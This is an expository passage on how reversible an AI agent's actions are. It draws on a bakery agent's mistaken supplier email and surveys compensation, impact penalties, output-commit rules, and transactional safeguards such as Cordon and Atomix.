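
A less demanding definition ignores differences that nobody cares about. Write $s' \sim s$ if two states match in every chosen respect. An action $a$ is then reversible up to $\sim$ in a state $s$ if some sequence of actions leads from the result of $a$ to a state $s'$ with

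$$s' \sim s.$$

If $\sim$ means "identical", this is the original definition. If it treats all states as equivalent, every action is reversible.

Software engineers already rely on such equivalences. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of how computer systems recover from errors, gives the example of inserting an entry in a database index and then deleting it. The index then has the same entries as before, but the bits that store it are probably different. Someone who cares only about the entries can call this a perfect reversal.

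Deciding what must be restored is harder when people value the same thing for different reasons. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot whose fastest route lies through a shallow pool, but a bucket is in the way, filled with water that has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If the robot kicks the bucket into the pool, it can easily refill it, which is enough if people care only about the amount of water. If they need that exact balance of salts for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water was the last bathwater of somebody's late husband, nothing can restore it.

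Armstrong concludes that any measure of reversibility needs some information about human preferences. An agent can't solve the problem by always avoiding the bucket, because almost every action does irreparable harm by some possible standard, and an agent that avoided all such harm could do almost nothing.

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, objected in the comments that the method "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue various goals, so it doesn't need to compare molecules. Krakovna replied that molecules were a distraction from Armstrong's point, which was that a measure with no information about what people value can't distinguish a precious bucket from an ordinary one, whatever it compares. Turner called this a cogent summary but said a deeper disagreement remained about what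 such measures are for.

Krakovna also suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, and said that an agent might infer which states those are from how people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agreed that an agent needs to know only part of human preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, proposed judging a difference by its later consequences. If the bucket's water is meant for a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, an agent could work out that the salts matter without consulting anyone. The proposal doesn't help with the bathwater, which has no such consequences.

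For the supplier email, the choice of respects determines how long the action stays reversible:

| What has to match | How long the email is reversible |
|---|---|
| The contents of the mailbox | As long as recall works |
| The flour that the supplier holds for the bakery | Until the resale, or longer if the pizzeria will return the flour |
| The flour, and whether the supplier expects to deliver it | The same, if the agent also corrects the mistake |
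| The flour, the expectation, and whether the supplier has heard of a cancellation | Until the supplier reads the email |

If a designer leaves people's minds out of the comparison, an agent can leak a secret, delete the message and count the leak as undone. But if the designer includes everything people remember, almost any action that somebody observes becomes irreversible. The measure then can't distinguish a leaked secret from a chair that the agent moved and put back while someone was watching.

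A middle position is to count memories only if they change what people do. Colombo and Pace describe a test of this kind for databases, by Korth, Levy and Silberschatz. A correction is sound if everything that depends on the original transaction turns out exactly as it would have without that transaction. If the test were applied to people, the supplier's memory of the cancellation would not matter as long as the supplier kept treating the bakery the same way. If the supplier now phoned to confirm every order, the correction would fail the test.

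This test excludes many harmless memories, but it has two weaknesses. The agent can't apply it in time, because the supplier may not act on what it remembers until it makes a credit decision months later. It also ignores any interest in privacy for its own sake. If a stranger reads someone's medical records and never acts on them, nothing turns out differently, but the patient wouldn't agree that the leak had been undone.

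### Compensation, and who accepts what remains

Compensation is a further action meant to make up for an effect that nobody can remove. Both the original action and the compensation stay on record, as when a bookkeeper corrects an error with a balancing entry. Colombo and Pace contrast this with rollback, which leaves no evidence of the original action or its reversal.

Colombo and Pace illustrate the method with an online bookshop. The shop takes a book out of stock, packs it while charging the customer, and then books a courier. Each completed step has a compensating one. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer, then returns the book to stock and emails the customer about the failed order. If a compensating step itself fails, a human operator takes over. Formal proofs that such systems work usually assume that every compensation succeeds completely,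 which they say is rarely true in practice.

Compensation suits the supplier email well because it doesn't require anyone to forget anything. The agent can correct the mistake, pay the pizzeria to return the flour and apologise to the supplier, but it is hard to decide when that is enough.

*Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable and treats a correction as the compensation. An action is compensable if a further action can leave the world in a state "acceptable under the new specification", meaning the user's original request plus any changes the user has made since. The user's instructions therefore determine what is acceptable, and the supplier who received the email has no say, although it has to deal with the correction.

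The theory also includes a proposition that if a compensable action conflicts with the user's new instructions, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. This follows directly from the definition, but it means that a better planner can't remove the need to correct a sent email, so designers have to change the tools or postpone the sending. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, an agent that used the theory to decide how far to go back did about as well as one that started over, while wasting about a fifteenth as many steps. The tools were simulated, so no recipient could ignore a correction or object to it.

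*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also treats an erroneous notification as something an agent can compensate for with a cancellation message. The paper's system operates ordinary applications on a user's behalf. Before it rolls anything back, it shows which effects it can't compensate for automatically, to avoid "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface, although the agent's actions had the same outcomes in both. The participants were users, so the study didn't measure whether people who receive a cancellation message consider the matter settled.

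Waghmare and Sufi put the same email in their highest class because it discloses information to an outsider. *Revisable by Design* considers whether the user's task can still succeed, whereas Waghmare and Sufi consider whether anyone can take the information back.

Neither classification suits every email. A cancellation contains no secret, and a quick call may settle the matter, so treating it as irreversible adds an approval request that the bakery may not need. If a payroll file goes to the wrong company, a correction can explain the mistake, but the recipient still knows everyone's salary. A designer who wants one rule for all email should probably choose the stricter one, because an unnecessary request takes only a moment and a leaked file can't be recovered. If the agent can reliably tell the two kinds of message apart, classifying them by content would be better.

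Waghmare and Sufi also let one party decide whether compensation is acceptable. Their R2 class allows a limited difference that the principal, here the bakery, accepts. Suppose the pizzeria returns the flour for €60, when replacement flour would have cost the bakery €100. The bakery is satisfied, and the pizzeria has accepted too, since it set the price. But the supplier has spent an hour arranging the return, and nobody has offered it anything. The compensation is complete by the bakery's standard, but it wouldn't be if everyone affected had to accept the result.

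### Keeping people's options open

The last definition concerns what people can still do. Attainable utility preservation applies this idea to the agent. A designer chooses $n$ other goals, each with its own reward function. For goal number $i$, the attainable utility $V_i(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued that goal. Krakovna and colleagues define the penalty as the average change from the baseline $b$ to the present state $s$:

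$$\text{penalty}=\frac{|V_1(s)-V_1(b)|+\cdots+|V_n(s)-V_n(b)|}{n}.$$

Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of this formula, with one goal for reaching each possible state and a penalty only for losses. The formula's absolute values make gains count too, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring more power than it needs. The hope is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals will also have a large effect on the things people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends this approach by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the agent is in use, which gives formal guarantees about how often the agent violates a limit.

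Suppose the bakery's agent has four such goals: getting flour, getting sugar, updating the website and answering customers. At first it can fully achieve each one, so each has a value of 1. If the cancellation reduces the value for flour to 0.2, the penalty is $0.8/4=0.2$. If another supplier could easily fill the order, the value might fall only to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.025. The measure therefore accounts for good substitutes, which a measure of exact return can't do.

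But all four values describe what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and related methods protect the agent's own options. If the cancellation ruined the supplier, the penalty would rise only to the extent that this made the agent's goals harder to achieve.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's abilities with other people's prospects. This is the earlier method behind the kitchen experiments, in which everyone sees the whole state. As in the kitchen, the agent receives an additional reward when it finishes its task, here $\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$ for ending in state $s'$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weight $\alpha_2$ the caring coefficient. They propose several ways to measure other people's prospects, $F$, from the possible value functions $V$ and their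 probabilities $P(V)$, including these three:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_{\text{average}}(s')&=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),\\
F_{\text{worst}}(s')&=\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s'),\\
F_{\text{no harm}}(s')&=\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last version, the no-harm one, compares each person's prospects with the starting state $s_0$ and ignores any improvement. In a small test, the agent had to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with. Using the average, it put the doll close to most of them. Using the worst case, it put the doll where the person farthest away had the shortest walk. Using the no-harm version, it left the doll in place, because moving it would have left one of the others worse off.

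A larger test used a simulated workshop with one key. Two agents each had to build a box, which required the key, and then leave. Each agent lost a point per step. In the version where they worked at the same time, the first agent received a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward at every step. The second agent followed a fixed routine.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
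|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile for the first agent once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. In this test, a very small amount of consideration for the second agent therefore prevented nearly all the harm. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent gives up eight points for the other to gain eight, which doesn't improve the total.

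Keeping people's options open is still a different promise from undoing an action. Suppose that the bakery, the supplier and the pizzeria each have prospects worth 10 before the email, and that the agent gives the three equal weight:

| Situation | Bakery | Supplier | Pizzeria | Average | No-harm version | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the email | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
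| After the resale | 4 | 11 | 13 | 9.3 | 8 | 4 |
| After the agent buys flour elsewhere | 9 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9.7 | 9 |

Judged by the average, the mistaken email followed by a replacement order is better than no mistake, because the pizzeria's gain outweighs the bakery's loss. The no-harm version removes that advantage. But even under that version, the agent recovers most of the loss without undoing anything. The pizzeria still has the flour, and the supplier still thinks the bakery cancelled.

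A measure of options can also fail to reflect what somebody has lost if something else takes its place. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its control could stay the same. Relative reachability would still count the loss of the sushi, because it compares the reachability of each state separately.

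Protecting one person's options can restrict another's. In one test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, someone had a garden on the shortest path to an exit. An agent with a high caring coefficient for that person fenced the garden, so everyone who came later had to take a longer route.

The method also needs a realistic set of value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say how an agent would learn one. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. In some cases, an agent could avoid the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task. They prove that this can't happen if the agent loses reward at every step, future rewards count in full and some policy is certain to finish the task.

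The promise is easier to keep than a promise to undo, because it depends only on what people can do from now on and doesn't require anyone to forget anything. For the same reason, it doesn't cover losses people have already suffered. If the bakery had to close for the morning, a delivery at noon restores its ability to bake but not the morning's sales.

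## Keeping an effect back until it need not be undone

Compensation and the other weaker standards deal with effects that somebody has already observed. If an agent drafts an email to a supplier and deletes it before sending, the supplier has nothing to remember, and the agent returns to the earlier state. Release is the moment an effect leaves the agent's control and others can observe it. Until then, the agent can undo the effect exactly, without anyone else's help.

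A designer can take advantage of this by postponing release. Engineers who build systems that survive crashes have worked out how long to wait in those systems.

### The output commit rule

When a crashed program goes back to its last checkpoint, the outside world doesn't go back with it. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't take a character off the page. So before a system sends any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

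In a cash machine, the rule works like this:

1. The machine saves the customer's request, because it may not be able to get the same request again after a crash.
2. It approves the withdrawal and calculates the new balance. Nobody outside can see this yet, so if the machine crashes it can simply start again.
3. It saves the result in storage that survives a crash.
4. It hands over the cash.

If a cash machine dispensed the money before saving the new balance, a crash in between would leave the customer with both the money and the old balance.

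Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, worked out what a program must save to recover correctly from a crash. In their example, a program tosses a coin, prints "heads", crashes, restarts, tosses again and prints "tails". Either result would have been fine, but no correct run prints both. To prevent this, the program must save, before printing, every event that led to the output and could have turned out differently. A language model's reply is such an event, since the model may write something else the second time. An agent should therefore save the final text of an email before sending it.

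If the machine crashes during step 4, it may still be unable to determine afterwards whether the cash came out. Lowell and colleagues allow a recovered program to repeat earlier output, because preventing all repeats is very hard and users can probably overlook them. That is reasonable for text on a screen but not for cash. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize and ignore a second copy of the same request.

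The rule's bigger limitation is that it protects against crashes but not mistakes. If the bakery's agent saved its cancellation email before sending it, the email would still be wrong. Saving can even make an error persist after a restart. Lowell and colleagues put seven kinds of programming error into a text editor and a database program, and collected about 50 crashes of each kind. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error took effect, and it failed again when restarted from that state. Other studies had found that most bugs recur every time a program runs. From both results, Lowell and colleagues estimated that automatic recovery would be impossible after about 90% of crashes caused by a program's own bugs, though they called it questionable to generalise from two programs.

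One recommendation is that programs check for errors immediately before saving. For an agent, releasing an effect should similarly depend on two conditions: the system won't lose the state that produced the effect, and nobody will later want to go back to before it. Saving the state can guarantee that a crash won't lose it. The second condition depends on people's judgement, and checking and waiting only make it more likely to hold.

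### Cordon: checking a whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats everything an agent does for one task as a transaction. The system intercepts the agent's tool calls and separates their effects. Changes to local files go into a private copy, which the agent sees on later reads but nobody else can see. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks it as a whole. If it passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real folder and releases what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

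Some harm is visible only when an agent's steps are considered together. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares to post the summary in a team's chat. Each step is routine, but the summary may leak the key. Cordon tracks which results went into which later ones, so it can trace the message back to the logs before anyone in the chat reads it.

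To test this, Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine existing kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, such as deleting many files at once. With no protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The existing defences stopped 14 in time, missed 26, and noticed five only after the effect had happened. Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon was designed to catch these kinds of risk, so it would probably do worse on risks that its rules don't describe.

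On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without protection and 31.4 seconds when somebody approved every request. Waiting for an owner who is away from their desk would add far more time.

In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon completely restored the local files in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Git's simplest undo commands left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any of the trials.

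A mistaken cancellation is harder to catch than a leaked key because it contains no secret and goes to a supplier that the agent is allowed to contact. Cordon's rules require an action to fit the user's current intent, but the check can catch this mistake only with a reliable account of what the bakery's owner wants.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to finish

An action can also be wrong because another agent is about to change the facts it depends on. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by delaying an irreversible action until all earlier work that could affect it has finished.

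When an agent tries to send an email, Atomix keeps the email and returns a reply saying that it is queued. Once the agent has finished its part of the task, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, so that nothing more can enter it. Every transaction $T$ has a number, $e(T)$, that gives its place in the order. Every resource $r$, such as a file or a customer's order, has a marker called a frontier. Atomix may release the email only when

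$$\text{frontier}(r)\ \ge\ e(T)\quad\text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ read or would affect.}$$

The coordinating program may move a resource's frontier up to $e$ only after every transaction numbered below $e$ that uses the resource has finished. Atomix then checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it discards the email and the agent tries again.

Suppose the bakery has two agents. In transaction 1, a sales agent is entering a large wedding order. In transaction 2, the purchasing agent looks up the flour stock, sees plenty, and writes to the supplier to cancel the next delivery. The frontier for the stock record can't reach 2 until the sales agent finishes. By then the wedding order has reserved most of the flour, so the purchasing agent's figure is out of date, and Atomix discards the email before the supplier sees it.

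Atomix holds back only some effects. If an agent books a trip, the hotel and car reservations go through at once because the agent can cancel them, and only the confirmation email waits. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see such a reservation before the transaction is final. If the trip is called off, the hotel will have seen a booking and a cancellation, so this part of the system relies on compensation.

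In their test of irreversible effects, an agent tried to send emails that the system was supposed to stop for one of five reasons: a tool had failed, a call had timed out, the agent had read outdated information, a final check had rejected the action, or the email belonged to an alternative plan that the system had dropped. They ran 100 trials for each reason.

| Method | Emails that got out, of 500 |
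|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Reserve each action, then confirm or cancel it | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to deliver. Two older methods stopped as many bad emails as Atomix, so the benefit comes from holding the email back. Atomix's advantage over them was that each new tool needed only 17 lines of code, compared with 50 and 30. The last row shows that Atomix depends on correct labels. If a developer labels email as something the agent can take back, Atomix does not hold it back.

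All five reasons give the system some sign that the email shouldn't go out. If an agent finishes its task normally but its email is wrong, Atomix releases the email unless a designer has added a check that catches the mistake.

### A ten-minute hold

Since no check catches every mistaken cancellation, the bakery could also hold every email in the agent's outbox for ten minutes. If anyone notices a mistake in that time, the agent deletes the email before it affects the supplier's mailbox, beliefs or stock.

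An "undo send" button in an email program generally works this way too. After the user clicks "send", the program holds the message for a short time, and the button stops it from leaving. The name is misleading because the button works only before the program sends the message.

The table compares holding an email back with recalling it after delivery, under the same assumptions as before. Recipients take 10 minutes on average to read an email, the agent takes 15 minutes on average to notice a mistake, both times vary randomly, and a recall takes another 5 minutes.

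| Policy | Chance that one recipient never reads the mistake | Chance that none of five reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Send at once, recall if necessary | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hold for ten minutes, no recall | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hold for ten minutes, then recall if necessary | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The first figure for the hold, $1-e^{-10/15}\approx 0.49$, is the probability that the agent notices the mistake within ten minutes. It is the same for any number of recipients, because nobody can read an email that hasn't been sent. A hold is therefore most useful for messages to large groups, where recall almost always fails.

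The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to notice a mistake during the hold as afterwards. That is often too optimistic, because people tend to discover their mistakes when somebody reacts to them. If the bakery would have learned of the cancellation only when the supplier rang to ask about it, the hold only delays everything by ten minutes. The hold helps only if something checks for mistakes during that time. For example, a second program could compare the email with the owner's instructions, or the owner could see a list of emails about to go out.

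Longer holds catch more mistakes, but with diminishing returns. Under the same assumptions, catching 90% would take about 35 minutes. Suppose that one email in a hundred is a mistake that would cost the bakery €300, and that each minute of delay costs five cents. The first minute of waiting catches about a fifteenth of the mistakes, which saves about

$$0.01\times €300\times\tfrac{1}{15}=€0.20$$

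per email. As fewer unnoticed mistakes remain, the saving shrinks, and it falls below five cents after about 21 minutes. If each minute of delay costs 50 cents, the agent should send the email immediately. So the right hold depends on the message, and a single setting for all email will be too long for some messages and too short for others.

### When waiting causes harm of its own

Holding back a message can cause harm when the other person needs an answer by a certain time. Suppose the supplier writes at 9:00 that another customer wants the bakery's flour, and asks the bakery to reply by 9:05 if it still needs the flour. The agent writes "yes" at 9:01, but the reply sits in the outbox until 9:11. The supplier takes the silence as a no and sells the flour. The agent can still delete its unsent reply without a trace, but that won't reverse the sale.

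Here the agent changed what the supplier believed without releasing anything. Holding a message leaves the recipient's beliefs unchanged only if the recipient wasn't expecting to hear anything in that time. A designer could exempt replies with a deadline from the hold, but the agent would then have no protection against mistakes in some of its most urgent messages.

Delays can also reveal information. If the agent holds only the emails that a check has marked as doubtful, a regular correspondent may learn that a slow reply means somebody had doubts about sending it. Holding every email for the same time avoids this but also delays the harmless ones.

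Holding messages back is even harder in a conversation, because an agent negotiating a flour price can't write its second message until the supplier answers the first. Cordon and Atomix can postpone release until the end of a task only if the agent can finish the task without a reply. The agent could hold each message separately, but holding six messages for ten minutes each adds an hour, and none can be taken back once sent. It can still hold the most consequential message. For example, it might ask about prices freely and wait before accepting an offer, although the supplier learns from the questions alone that the bakery is thinking about its costs.

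A task may also end with several irreversible actions. Suppose the agent has to cancel one supplier and place an order with another. Atomix holds both emails, but it has to release them one after the other. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, the bakery has no supplier. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no system of this kind can prevent that unless the receiving services let it confirm both actions together. Atomix can only stop and report which action went through.

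### Restoring an artificial recipient

Now suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which reads the cancellation at 10:00. If the supplier has a checkpoint of the agent from 9:59, it can restore the agent to its state before it had read the cancellation, which it could not do with a person.

The bakery can't do this itself, so it has to ask. The checkpoint must also cover every place the message left a trace, which may be much more than the agent's current conversation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier tasks. When somebody asks such an agent to forget a fact, copies may remain in its logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and learned skills.

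| Where the cancellation may have gone | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|
| The agent's current conversation | Return it to 9:59 |
| Its stored memories, and summaries made from them | Restore the whole store, or delete the entry and rebuild every summary that used it |
| Skills or model weights that the agent has updated since | Restore the earlier version |
| Other agents that it told | Return each of them to a point before it was told |
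| Employees who read its report | Nothing will work |

Restoring a whole memory store also erases everything else the agent learned after 9:59. Deleting only the cancellation avoids that, but the supplier then has to know which memories came from the cancellation, and summaries often don't record their sources. The supplier may not even know what its agent has stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memories that an AI assistant had kept about its users, which found that the assistant had created 96% of them without the user asking.

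Restoration is much easier if the message hasn't yet entered long-term memory. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps its failed attempts out of its memory and stores only results that have passed a check. A supplier's agent could treat incoming mail similarly, holding a cancellation for ten minutes before remembering it or acting on it. If the bakery's correction arrived in that time, the agent could discard both messages. Holding a message at the receiving end has an advantage over holding it at the sending end, because the recipient knows how urgent the matter is for its own business.

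Few systems offer anything like this. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include works on restoring an agent's memory, backing out of a half-finished task and, most rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world. The count of 27 is uncertain, since two people who independently classified a sample of the works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either of them had marked as offering rollback. But the gap between 269 and 27 is too large for such disagreement to explain. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information has been corrupted, or what resources it takes.

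### When the agent goes back and the world doesn't

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can do damage if the agent has acted since then. Suppose the supplier's agent paid a mill's invoice at 10:30, and at noon the supplier restores the agent to its state at 9:59. The agent finds the invoice listed as unpaid and pays it again. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues on why ordinary protection against duplicates may fail here. After a restoration, a language model tends to write a slightly different request, so the outside service treats it as a new one. A restored agent may also reuse a permission it has already used up, such as an approval for a single purchase.

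The Atomix experiments included a similar failure. When tool calls failed at random 30% of the time, returning to a checkpoint and retrying completed 16 of 30 shopping-service tasks cleanly, almost as many as Atomix's 17. But it did much worse in the email test because retrying could send an email again, a difference that a count of completed tasks alone would not have shown.

The usual remedy is to keep a record of outside effects that isn't rolled back when the agent is restored. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The supplier could give its restored agent such a record, which would show that the mill has been paid.

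But the record would also show any sale that the agent made because of the cancellation. If the agent sold the bakery's flour at 11:00, the restored agent remembers that the flour is set aside for the bakery, reads that it went to a pizzeria, and may well work out that the bakery cancelled. If the supplier leaves the sale out of the record, the agent will promise the bakery the flour, which is no longer in the warehouse. So after the sale, the supplier probably can't have an agent that knows where the flour is but doesn't know about the cancellation.
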